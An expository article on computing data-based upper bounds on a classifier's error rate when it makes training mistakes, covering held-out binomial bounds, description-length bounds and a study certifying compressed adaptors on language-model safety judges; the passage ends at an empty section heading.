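# Computable risk certificates for classifiers that make training mistakes

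## What is a risk certificate, and why do training mistakes matter?

A risk certificate is an upper limit, computed from data, on how often a classifier will be wrong on new inputs, and it holds with a stated confidence. A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories, such as a spam filter or a language model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. Developers usually describe a classifier by its accuracy on a particular set of labelled examples, whereas a certificate covers inputs that nobody has collected yet. The methods for computing certificates come from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what can be inferred from a sample about a rule learned from it.

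Suppose a company wants a filter that flags harmful text. Reviewers label 10,000 texts as harmful or harmless, and the company trains the filter on them. The trained filter disagrees with the reviewers on 300 of those texts. The company wants to know how often the filter will make mistakes on new text from users.

### Risk, error and confidence

The zero-one loss gives each of the filter's answers a score: 0 if its label matches the reviewers' label, 1 if it does not. A missed threat costs exactly as much as a wrongly flagged joke. The average of this loss over the training examples is the training error, here 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. The true risk is the probability that the filter errs on a new example from the data distribution, the source that produced the training texts and their labels. With h for the filter, x for a text, y for its label, n for the number of training examples and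 D for the data distribution:

true risk: R(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn from D

training error: r(h) = (number of i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

Nobody knows D, so the true risk can't be computed, but it can be bounded with high probability, as Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025) put it in *Sample Compression Unleashed*. "Error" here means disagreement with the label. If the reviewers systematically mistake sarcasm for abuse, a filter with a true risk of zero makes the same mistake.

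The examples must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every text comes from the same distribution D and no draw influences another. Ten thousand texts from forty prolific users would be hard to treat as independent, and a filter trained on last spring's messages may face a different distribution in winter. The theory assumes almost nothing else, and the guarantee has to hold for any D.

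Write S for the training set, A(S) for the classifier that the training procedure A produces from it, and B(S, δ) for the number that someone computes afterwards. B is a risk certificate if, for every D,

P( R(A(S)) ≤ B(S, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability, over the draw of S, that the certificate is false. If the company repeatedly collected new texts, trained a new filter and computed a new certificate with δ = 0.05, in the long run at most one certificate in twenty would understate the true risk of its filter. The 95% confidence describes this procedure. The theorem does not imply a 95% chance that the filter now on the company's servers is within its limit, since that particular filter either is or is not. Raising the confidence usually increases the certified risk only slightly, because δ tends to enter the formulas through ln(1/δ), which rises from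 about 3.0 to 6.9 when δ falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

### What makes a bound computable

Most upper bounds on risk in learning theory are not certificates. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, distinguishes empirical bounds from oracle bounds. An empirical bound contains only quantities that can be calculated from the data, so it gives a statement such as "the risk is at most 0.12, with probability at least 0.99". An oracle bound compares the trained classifier with the best one in its family. It can't be calculated without knowing D, because the risk of that best classifier depends on D. According to Alquier, oracle bounds still help to determine whether a larger sample could improve on the 0.12 or whether the family of classifiers can do no better.

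Unknown constants are the other common obstacle. Garatti and Campi (2026) prove in *Learning by Compression* that, for a broad class of learning procedures, the true risk is at most k/N + O(1/√N). Here N is the number of training examples, and k is the number of those examples needed to rebuild the classifier, plus the number of others it gets wrong. The O-notation gives the rate at which the second term, the margin, shrinks as N grows, but not its size. At N = 10,000, the margin could be 0.01 or 0.5. The proof contains an explicit version of the bound that the company could put on a data sheet. Its margin is the larger of 1/√N and 2 ln(1/δ)/√N, which is about six percentage points for 10,000 texts and δ = 0.05.

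Whether the constant matters depends on the bound's purpose. Hussain, Laviolette and colleagues (2007), in *Revised Loss Bounds for the Set Covering Machine and Sample-Compression Loss Bounds*, list three: to justify the form of a learning algorithm, to choose its settings, and to give users a measure of performance. A bound with an unknown constant can serve the first purpose but not the third, which they judged "still to be realized" at the time.

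A computed bound can also be valid but useless. It is certain, for example, that every classifier errs on at most 100% of inputs, and a bound no better than a trivial one like this is called vacuous. How low a bound must be to count as non-vacuous is partly a matter of taste. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *The Set Covering Machine*, call their bound non-trivial because it is always less than one, but it has the form 1 − exp(−x), which stays below one even when x is large enough to make the bound 0.9999. A stricter test for the filter is to compare it with a rule that never flags anything. If 4% of incoming texts are harmful, that rule has a true risk of 4%, so a certificate of 12% doesn't show whether the trained filter is any better.

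### Why a low training error certifies nothing

Had the company fixed its filter before seeing the 10,000 texts, the 3% would be good evidence. For a fixed classifier, Alquier derives from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points. But the inequality covers only a filter fixed in advance, and the company's training procedure picked this one from a vast number of possible filters because it did well on these texts.

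Selecting a classifier for its low training error can make that error much lower than the true risk. For example, if 1,024 filters label ten texts as harmful or harmless by coin flips, each filter has one chance in 1,024 of labelling all ten correctly, and the probability that at least one does is about 63%. If that filter is selected, its training error is zero, but its true risk is 50%.

Garatti and Campi give an example in which the gap between training error and true risk is as wide as possible. The training set is N points drawn uniformly at random from the circumference of a circle. The learning procedure returns their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all, which here is a polygon with its corners on the circle. The hypothesis is wrong about any point outside the hull. Every training point is a corner of the polygon, so the training error is 0. A new point from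 the circumference falls outside the polygon unless it lands exactly on one of the training points, which has probability zero, so the true risk is 1. Both values are the same for every N.

The corresponding filter has seen only harmless texts, represents each as a point in space, and flags any text that lies outside the region they span. It raises no false alarms on its training texts, but if harmless texts are arranged like points on a circle, it flags every new harmless text.

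If the same procedure is used on points drawn uniformly from the whole disc, the training error is still 0. But most points now fall in the interior, the expected number of corners grows only like the cube root of N, and the true risk shrinks towards zero. A formula that uses only the training error and the number of points must give the same bound for the circle and the disc, and that bound must be 100% to be valid on the circle. So a certificate needs another input. Garatti and Campi's bound uses k, the number of points needed to rebuild the hull. On the circle all N points are needed, so k/N = 1, which matches the true risk, while in the disc k/N shrinks towards zero as N grows. Other training-data certificates measure something different, but each adds a penalty for how much the data have shaped the classifier.

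### The consistent and the non-consistent case

The hull made no training errors and the company's filter made 300. In learning theory, a classifier is in the consistent case if it makes no errors on the training examples that the bound counts, and in the non-consistent case if it makes any. Some bounds leave part of the training data out of the error count, so errors on that part don't affect which case applies.

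Much of the early theory assumed consistency. According to Alquier, the phrase "probably approximately correct", the source of the "PAC" in PAC-Bayes, comes from Leslie Valiant's work on the case where some rule in the family labels everything perfectly. Many certificates for classifiers with errors descend from a result that also assumed consistency. In *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1986) considered a classifier that labels all m of its training examples correctly and can be rebuilt from k of them. They proved that its true risk exceeds ε with probability less than C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of m.

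A rule that errs on more than a share ε of all texts labels one random text correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and m − k independent texts in a row with probability below (1 − ε)^(m−k), which is the second factor. For large m, a run without errors is therefore strong evidence of low risk. But the theorem covers only runs without errors, so whether the rule makes one error or 300, the company gets no bound on its risk.

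Discarding the 300 texts that the filter misread and certifying it on the remaining 9,700 does not give a valid certificate, because the bound must account for choosing which examples to drop after seeing the answers. For example, a filter that flips a coin gets about 5,000 of the 10,000 texts right, so it too has a perfect record once the others are discarded. Solving (1 − ε)^5,000 = 0.05 then "certifies" a true risk of at most 0.06% for a filter that is wrong half the time.

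Non-consistency matters in practice because good classifiers often make training errors, and better engineering cannot always prevent them. Some labels are wrong. Two reviewers may give the same sentence opposite labels, and any filter will then get one of the two wrong, so a hundred such pairs among the 10,000 texts guarantee at least a hundred errors. The same words can also belong to different classes depending on context that the filter cannot see. For example, "I'm going to kill you" is a threat in one conversation and banter in another. A simple model, such as a list of keywords, may also be unable to express the boundary between the classes.

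Training errors can also be deliberate. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor argue that on noisy data a simple rule with a few training errors may be preferable to a complicated one with none. Their algorithm can stop early and leave some examples misclassified. They cite the support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can and often does better on new data when its settings permit some training errors.

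A flexible enough model can be trained until it makes no training errors. Pick-To-Learn, a training procedure that Bazinet and colleagues apply to neural networks, is designed to do this. It trains on a small subset, adds the example with the largest loss, retrains, and repeats until no errors remain outside the subset. The resulting certificate depends on the size of the subset, so each mislabelled text that has to be added makes the certificate worse, even though the final model makes no errors on the remaining examples.

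### How errors entered the formulas

Littlestone and Warmuth had already seen the problem. Near the end of their manuscript, they allow up to l misses by moving the missed examples into the subset that the bound sets aside. This loosens the bound because more subsets are possible and fewer examples are left as evidence, effects that the company's shortcut left out.

Marchand and Shawe-Taylor then built a practical learning algorithm around a bound of this type. Their set covering machine classifies with a short combination of "balls", regions centred on individual training examples. The bound depends on the number of balls and the number of training errors on each class, and it seemed extremely tight in their experiments. Five years later Hussain and colleagues, including Marchand and Shawe-Taylor, showed that it was false. The proof had taken the number of positive examples in the sample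 as given, but then multiplied by the probability of drawing that number.

The filter example shows the consequences. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless texts, a rule with no balls flags everything, so it is wrong about all 5,000 harmless texts. There is only one way to choose 5,000 errors out of 5,000, so the term that should penalise the errors is ln 1 = 0. At δ = 0.05, the formula therefore returns a risk of about 0.45% for a filter whose training error is 50%. Tight-looking numbers on benchmark data had not exposed the mistake. Hussain and colleagues replaced the theorem with one that bounds the errors on the two classes separately.

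Laviolette, Marchand and Shah (2005) had already proposed a more general risk bound in *Margin-Sparsity Trade-Off for the Set Covering Machine*. They later described it as applying to any algorithm whose classifiers can be specified by a subset of the training set and a string of additional information. In the form that Bazinet and colleagues restate, the bound uses the number of errors on training examples outside the subset, which need not be zero. It limits the risk by binomial tail inversion, which finds the largest error rate at which that many errors or fewer would still have at least a chosen probability. Every quantity in the formula is known once training ends.

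The two cases are still sometimes confused. As Garatti and Campi restate their 2023 theorem, k includes the training errors outside the subset, so the theorem covers a filter with 300 errors as well as one with none. Bazinet and colleagues, however, place it among the guarantees for the consistent case, which is how Pick-To-Learn uses it.

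## How do held-out examples certify a fixed classifier?

The simplest way to certify a classifier that makes mistakes is to test it on labelled examples that had no influence on it. The resulting held-out certificate needs no penalty for training, because the test examples played no part in it. Suppose the company improves its filter and freezes the new version. Reviewers then label 1,000 fresh texts, and the filter's labels differ from theirs on 20. Its test error is 2%, and the company wants to know how far above 2% the true risk could be.

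### From an error count to a certificate

For a frozen classifier, each fresh example works like the flip of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability p, where p is the true risk. The flips are independent and have the same bias, so the number of errors X among m examples follows the binomial distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, builds the certificate from this fact alone. The probability of k errors or fewer is

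P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(m−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

The formula depends on the classifier only through p, so it applies equally to a list of keywords and to a neural network with a trillion parameters.

The company knows k and m but not p, so it uses the formula in reverse and tries out values of p. A filter with a true risk of 2.5% makes 20 errors or fewer in about 18% of such tests, so the observed result would be unremarkable. With a true risk of 3%, it does so in only 3.3% of tests. If δ = 0.05, the company rules out every value of p at which a count this low has a probability below 5%. The probability falls steadily as p rises, so there is a single cut-off, which a computer finds by bisection. Here it is 2.89%, or about 2.9%. This procedure is binomial tail inversion:

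U(k) = the largest p for which P(X ≤ k) ≥ δ.

Langford's test set bound guarantees that, for every data distribution and every fixed classifier, the true risk is at most U(k) with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if a filter's true risk is 3%, it makes 20 errors or fewer with probability 3.3%, and 21 or fewer with probability 5.2%. The certificate is therefore below 3%, and so false, only when the filter makes 20 errors or fewer. For any other true risk, the counts that lead to a false certificate also have a combined probability below δ.

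This bound is based on the confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which many statistics packages still offer under their names. A standard 95% interval is two-sided and allows up to a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper end, 3.1% in the example, is therefore a certificate with δ = 0.025.

If the filter makes no errors, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^m. Setting it equal to δ gives p = 1 − δ^(1/m), which is slightly less than ln(1/δ)/m. For 1,000 texts and δ = 0.05, that is 3.0/1,000, or 0.3%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) notes that robotics researchers commonly evaluate a learned control policy on fewer than 50 trials. At the same δ, even 50 trials without a failure would certify only that the failure rate is at most about 6%.

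Many people use a rougher method, which treats the test error as normally distributed and adds a multiple of its estimated standard deviation. Langford compared the two methods on decision trees trained on a collection of public datasets. Some of the normal intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and when a tree made no test errors the interval had zero width, which would mean that its true risk was certainly zero. But a filter with a true risk of 0.1% makes no errors on 1,000 texts 37% of the time. The rougher method is also too optimistic for the company's 20 errors. It gives an upper limit of 2.73%, and for a filter with a true risk of 2.8%, its limit falls below the true risk in 7% of tests instead of the intended 5%.

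### In what sense no tighter bound exists

Langford calls the binomial bound "essentially, perfectly tight", and Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues describe it as tight among test set bounds for zero-one loss in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021). The bound is tight among rules whose upper limit on the risk is computed from the error count, holds with confidence 1 − δ whatever the true risk, and never falls as the count rises.

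If another rule lowered the limit for 20 errors from 2.89% to 2.8%, its limit for every count from 0 to 20 would be 2.8% or less, because fewer errors can't give a higher limit. But a filter with a true risk of 2.85% makes 20 errors or fewer in nearly 6% of tests, and its certificate under this rule would be false in all of them. The same argument works for any reduction at any count. *On Construction of the Smallest One-Sided Confidence Interval* (Wang, 2010) credits the general result for a single proportion to Bol'shev in 1965 and, independently, to Wang in 2006.

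The condition on larger counts matters because without it, no valid bound is the best one for every sample. Learned-Miller and Bissias (2025) prove this in *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean* for lower bounds on the mean of a distribution over a known, finite set of values, with samples of two or more. Swapping errors and correct answers extends the result to upper bounds on the error rate. For example, the company could declare before the test that exactly 20 errors is the best possible result, better than zero. It could then certify about 2.5% after 20 errors, but I doubt anyone would want this rule, because it would also raise the bound after a flawless test from 0.3% to about 2.5%.

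Clopper and Pearson's bound is still slightly loose. Error counts are whole numbers, so the failure rate usually stays somewhat below δ, as with the 3.3% above. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the confidence level exact and the bound tighter. For the company's 20 errors, the equivalent limit would be between 2.8% and 2.9%, depending on the random number. The gain is small, and the method has the drawback that two teams with identical test results would publish different certificates.

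### Looser bounds and their uses

Binomial tail inversion needs a computer, which was once a reason to prefer simpler formulas. It also needs a count of errors, which some losses don't provide. The usual replacement starts from the binary KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two error rates q and p are:

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

According to the Chernoff bound, a classifier with a true risk p above k/m makes k errors or fewer with probability at most exp(−m · kl(k/m, p)). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for p gives binary KL inversion:

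the largest p for which kl(k/m, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m.

For 20 errors in 1,000 held-out examples, the right-hand side is 0.0030. The divergence between 0.02 and p reaches that value at p = 0.0328, so the certificate is about 3.3%.

The divergence kl(q, p) is never smaller than 2(p − q)², and substituting this lower bound gives Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2m). For 1,000 texts the margin is 3.9 percentage points, and the certificate rises to 5.9%.

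Both simplified bounds overstate how likely a filter is to do well on the test by luck. A filter with a true risk of 3% makes 20 errors or fewer with probability 3.3%. The Chernoff bound gives an upper limit of 14% for this probability, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 82%, so neither can rule out a risk of 3%.

| Test result (δ = 0.05) | Binomial tail inversion | Binary KL inversion | Hoeffding |
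|---|---|---|---|
| 0 errors in 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 3.87% |
| 20 errors in 1,000 | 2.89% | 3.28% | 5.87% |
| 0 errors in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| 200 errors in 10,000 | 2.25% | 2.36% | 3.22% |

When the classifier makes no errors on the held-out examples, binary KL inversion gives the exact bound, because kl(0, p) = ln(1/(1 − p)). With 1,000 examples, Hoeffding's bound is then about thirteen times as high as the exact one. The gap is smaller at high error rates. In Langford's example, a weather forecast always says "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. With a total δ of 0.1 split between the two ends of the interval, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, while the exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%. The difference could still matter here, because only the exact interval rules out a forecast no better than a coin flip.

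For right-or-wrong answers, there is now little reason to use anything but the binomial calculation. Binary KL inversion is useful when the loss is graded. *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables* (Foong, Bruinsma and Burt, 2022) proves that it holds, with the same ln(1/δ), for any loss between 0 and 1. The proof was written out because this extension was less well known than the binary case. An average loss of 0.02 over 1,000 examples gives an upper bound of 3.3%, whether the loss comes from 20 complete failures or many small ones.

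In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) study language models that judge whether another model's response is safe. Besides the judges' right-or-wrong classifications, they certify a loss of this kind, the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label. A judge that gives a harmful response a 70% chance of being harmful has a Brier loss of 0.09, a fraction that an error count cannot include.

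Hoeffding's bound is still useful for planning because its margin doesn't depend on the result. Before labelling anything, a team can work out that about 15,000 examples will keep the margin within one percentage point at δ = 0.05. The bound also appears in many proofs, where simplicity matters more than tightness.

### How the margin shrinks

In the table, when the filter makes no errors, ten times as many examples make the certificate ten times smaller, as the formula ln(1/δ)/m implies. When the filter errs on 2% of examples in both tests, the certificate's margin above 2% falls only from 0.89 to 0.25 percentage points.

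The test error varies from one sample to the next with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true risk and m is the number of examples. This follows from the variance of the error count given in *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023). At a fixed positive p, the standard deviation shrinks as 1/√m, so halving the margin takes about four times as many examples. It also shrinks as p approaches zero. For 1,000 examples, it is 1.6 percentage points at a true risk of 50% and 0.44 at 2%. Hoeffding's margin does not depend on p, so it is much too wide for accurate classifiers.

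Langford gives an inequality that contains both rates. The binomial margin is at most

√( 2 (k/m) ln(1/δ) / m ) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m.

When k = 0, the square-root term is zero and only the faster 1/m term remains. For 20 errors in 1,000 examples, the two terms are 1.1 and 0.6 percentage points, so both matter. For 200 errors in 10,000, they are 0.35 and 0.06, and the square-root term dominates. A classifier that cannot avoid mistakes, perhaps because some of its labels are wrong, eventually gets the slower 1/√m rate.

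### What the test requires

The proof assumes that p was fixed before anyone drew the test examples. Langford presents the test as a game between a learner and a verifier, and Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025) restate its rules in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*. The learner trains a model and hands it over before the verifier draws a sample and computes the bound. In practice, the company can collect the test texts earlier, provided they don't influence the filter.

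Everything that affects the filter's answers must stay fixed, including the threshold above which it flags a text and, for a language model, the wording of its instructions. If the company adjusts the threshold to fix some of the 20 errors, the old certificate does not cover the adjusted filter, and the same texts can't certify it in the same way. Choosing the best of several filters on one test set causes a similar problem.

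The sample must also be fresh, meaning that it consists of independent draws from the data distribution that played no part in building the model. Lamb and colleagues warn that held-out data must be separated carefully to avoid leakage. For instance, a test text that is a near copy of a training text measures memory more than performance on new inputs. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the sampling rule and the number of trials before the first trial. They warn that testing until enough results look good breaks the assumptions, as does testing while conditions change, such as when the light fades between robot trials. For teams that want to stop early, they point to confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid whenever testing stops.

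Identical distribution matters less than independence in the i.i.d. assumption. Suppose the company always tests on 500 chat messages and 500 emails, and the filter has a different error rate on each. The number of errors is then no longer binomial. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, show that Clopper and Pearson's one-sided limits are not fully valid for the average error rate in this situation, contrary to several published claims. But at confidence levels of 75% or more, their corrected upper limit differs from the usual one only when all examples but one are errors. So 2.9% is still a valid upper limit on the average of the two rates, though not necessarily on the error rate for a stream that is 90% email. The examples must still be independent, and Langford calls this the only assumption in the model that nobody can verify.

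### What it costs

The company can't train on the labelled examples it uses for the test. Langford points out that for some combinations of learning algorithm and problem, adding the test examples to the training set would reduce the true risk from 50% to zero. Those cases are extreme, but losing training examples can do serious harm whenever labels are scarce. Retraining on all the data after the test produces a different classifier, which the certificate doesn't cover. Cross-validation rotates the held-out part so that every example is used for both training and testing, but when Langford wrote, only weak general guarantees were known for some variants of it.

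Safety data are often scarce. Egida, the smallest of the four benchmarks that Lamb and colleagues use, has 792 training examples, so holding out a tenth leaves 79 for testing. A perfect score on those 79 certifies a risk of at most 3.7%. If a judge gets 16 wrong, which is close to the error rates they measured, the bound rises to 29%. Holding out more examples would tighten the bound but leave fewer for training.

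Lamb and colleagues' second complaint is that a held-out certificate gives no insight into why a model generalises. Their judges are existing safety models with a small trained add-on, called an adaptor. If a thousand-bit adaptor and a million-bit adaptor make the same number of held-out errors, they receive the same certificate. This is hardly a fault for someone who only needs a trustworthy number, but the certificate doesn't use the fact that the smaller adaptor can store far less about the training examples.

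## How does a short description of a model certify it?

With a description-length certificate, the company can use all its labelled texts both to train the filter and to certify it, but the certificate includes a penalty for every bit needed to write down the trained filter.

### Paying for the choice

Suppose the company tests ten candidate filters, each with a true risk of 3%, on the same 1,000 texts and keeps the one with the fewest errors. As before, a single filter with this risk has a 3.3% chance of a false certificate. If the ten filters err independently, the chance that the one the company keeps has a false certificate is about 28%, although the company meant to allow only 5%.

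The union bound fixes this problem. By this rule, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the company computes each of the ten certificates with δ = 0.005 instead of 0.05, the chance that any of them is false is at most 5%, so it can pick whichever filter it likes. For 20 errors in 1,000 texts, binomial tail inversion then gives a limit of 3.4% instead of 2.9%. With a million candidates, each gets δ = 0.00000005, and the limit for 20 errors is only 5.4%. The limit rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

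The candidates don't need equal shares of δ. If the company expects one filter to win, it can reserve half of δ for that filter and divide the rest among a million others. The favourite's limit for 20 errors is then 3.1%, and each of the others has a limit of 5.5%. In general, every candidate h gets a share P(h), and the shares add up to at most 1. The certificate for h uses δP(h) in place of δ, so

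P(at least one certificate is false) ≤ Σ δP(h) ≤ δ.

This is the weighted union bound. Combined with binary KL inversion, it gives a result that Guan and colleagues call the Occam's Razor bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate h satisfies

kl(r(h), R(h)) ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n,

so the certificate is again the largest R(h) that the inequality allows.

The inequality holds for all candidates at once, so it doesn't matter how the company picks one. It can train on the same texts, try a hundred settings or guess. But it must fix the shares before anyone sees the texts. Otherwise it could give all of δ to the candidate it picks, which would repeat its original mistake.

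The union bound is pessimistic when candidates resemble each other. A thousand nearly identical filters tend to have misleadingly low error on the same samples, but the bound adds up their probabilities as if each filter did so on different samples. Even so, Langford proves that the Occam's Razor bound can't be improved without extra information.

### From shares to bits

A trained neural network comes from a set of candidates far too large to list, so the company needs a rule for assigning the shares, which a code provides. The company first fixes a decoder, a program that turns strings of bits into filters. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no filter's string is the beginning of another's. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free code.

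A filter whose string has L bits gets the share 2^(−L). In the example, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Such shares always add up to at most 1, which is known as Kraft's inequality. If we flip a fair coin and write down 0 or 1 until the result matches one of the strings, the probability of matching a particular string of L bits is 2^(−L). We can match only one string, because no string is the beginning of another, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

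Substituting 2^(−L) for P(h) gives the description-length certificate:

kl(r(h), R(h)) ≤ ( L ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

Each extra bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator. Halving δ costs exactly as much as one more bit.

Suppose the company's filter is a list of 20 keywords from a dictionary of 65,536 words. Each keyword takes 16 bits, and nine more bits encode the length of the list, for a total of 329 bits. If the filter gets 300 of the 10,000 training texts wrong, its certificate with δ = 0.05 is about 8.2%. With 200 keywords and the same number of errors, the description takes 3,214 bits and the certificate rises to 28%.

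Ordinary computer files are not prefix-free, because one file can be the beginning of another. The usual solution is to put the file's length in front of it, written in a prefix-free code. Lamb and colleagues use the Elias δ code, which encodes a length of 80 bits in 11 bits and a length of one million bits in 28, so the overhead matters only for very small models.

The decoder can be as large as the company likes. It can contain a complete language model, and none of that model's bits count towards L as long as nobody used the certifying examples to build it. L therefore measures only what the company added after seeing its texts. Instructions given to a language model also belong to the decoder and add nothing to L if they were written in advance, but they must be encoded and counted in L if they were chosen for their results on the certifying texts.

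### From image networks to language models

A neural network with a million 16-bit weights has a description of 16 million bits, which would make the bound vacuous for any dataset of ordinary size. Wenda Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that compressing image networks could make bounds of this type non-vacuous, even at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds for image networks in 2022 and extended the method to language models in 2024. To shorten the description, they combined low-rank updates with training in a random subspace, a small set of directions in which the weights may move. According to Lamb and colleagues, the work on language models bounds a model's loss when it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Such a bound helps explain why large models generalise, but it doesn't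 limit how often a model will mislabel harmful text.

### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues certify this second kind of error for their safety judges. The certified risk applies to a fixed source of prompts and a fixed response generator, including the generator's settings and system prompt.

The judges start from five existing safety models, called guardrail models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Each is adapted to four benchmarks. Egida has 792 training examples, which contain attempts to trick models into harmful answers and responses from ten open-weight models. OpenAI Moderation has 1,344 examples, all of them prompts without responses. Aegis 2.0 has 28,984 examples, with labels that cover both prompt and response, and BeaverTails has 300,567 responses from a single model.

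The guardrail model, or backbone, stays frozen and belongs to the decoder. Training changes only the adaptor, which modifies the backbone's weights. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin trained matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

LoRA adaptors are small compared with the backbone but not with the number of training examples. On BeaverTails, they take 0.8 million to 28 million bits, or roughly 3 to 90 bits per training example.

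The study therefore also tests much smaller adaptors. For each weight matrix, LoRA-XS trains only a square matrix with 4 or 16 entries and gets everything else from the frozen weights. TinyLoRA replaces that square matrix with a few trained numbers that multiply fixed random matrices, and all the weight matrices in a layer can share the same trained numbers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which has 32 layers, the smallest version has 32 trained numbers, one per layer.

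These numbers still have to be rounded, or quantised. With two bits each, every number becomes −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. The 32 numbers then take 64 bits, but storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer takes another 512. The study's own variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole adaptor, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

The researchers then compress the result with Brotli, a general-purpose compression program, and keep whichever version is shorter. One extra bit records which version they kept, since compression can make very small files longer. The description also includes the random seed that generates the fixed matrices and the chosen settings. Recording a choice among eight configurations takes three bits, and a choice among a thousand would take ten. These bits again come from the union bound, which here accounts for the search over settings.

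The table gives the ranges across the five guardrail models, with δ = 0.05. All test errors are for quantised adaptors. For LoRA-XS and LoRA-GT, the study reports the setting with the tightest certificate. For LoRA, whose certificates are all vacuous, it reports the setting with the lowest test error.

| Benchmark | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-XS certificate | LoRA-GT certificate |
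|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 96.1–99.6% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 88.5–96.5% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 31.5–39.7% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 21.3–24.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT certificates are within two percentage points of the measured test errors. On Egida, they are about twice the test errors or more. These certificates, at 36% to 40%, still rule out a judge that guesses at random, but they would be of little use to someone who needs to know whether a judge errs on 10% or 20% of responses. Egida's test set has only 196 examples, so the test errors in that row are also rough estimates.

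LoRA-GT has the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss. In the 20 that use the Brier loss, its certificates range from 30.7% to 33.7% on Egida and from 12.9% to 16.0% on BeaverTails. The size of the backbone matters much less than the size of the adaptor. On BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard gets a certificate of 17.4% with either 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard gets 20.0%.

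The judges with the best certificates are not the most accurate ones. On Egida, LoRA-GT's test error is between 3 and 9 percentage points higher than LoRA's, depending on the backbone. For the smallest Llama Guard, LoRA-GT's error is 20.4% and LoRA's is 11.2%. A team that chose its judge by certificate alone would accept nearly twice as many errors in that case, but it would have a guarantee that the more accurate judge can't get by this method.

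### Checking one certificate by hand

The formula is simple enough to check for an 80-bit adaptor trained on Egida's 792 examples, assuming it gets 16% of them wrong. The Elias code adds 11 bits for the length, and multiplying the total of 91 bits by ln 2 gives 63.1.

Lamb and colleagues derive their certificate from a PAC-Bayes theorem, which also covers classifiers that choose a model at random. Its confidence term is ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). For 792 examples and δ = 0.05, this term equals 6.7. Adding the description-length term gives 69.8, and dividing by 792 gives 0.088. The largest p for which kl(0.16, p) is at most 0.088 is 0.348, so the certificate is about 35%.

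The published Egida certificates are slightly higher because the 80 bits leave out the seed, the choice of settings and the bit that records the compression. At this sample size, each additional bit raises the certificate by about a tenth of a percentage point. The actual training errors may also differ from 16%.

For a single fixed model, the larger confidence term isn't necessary. Guan and colleagues note a nearly identical excess when they compare the PAC-Bayes bound, applied to one model, with the Occam's Razor bound. Replacing the larger term with ln(1/δ) lowers the certificate in the example from 34.8% to 34.2%. Exact binomial tail inversion would reduce it to just under 34%. Shortening the description lowers the certificate far more than these better formulas, which lower it by about one point here. With a separate scale for each layer, the same adaptor would take 576 bits before compression,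 and its certificate would be 66%.

By the same calculation, a certificate for a classifier with 16% training error reaches 50%, the error rate of a coin flip, when the description takes about 0.37 bits per training example. That limits the adaptor to about 260 bits on Egida and about 110,000 bits on BeaverTails. Even the shortest LoRA description is far longer, at 0.8 million bits, and at the same training error its certificate on BeaverTails would be about 93%.

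### Fewer bits against more errors

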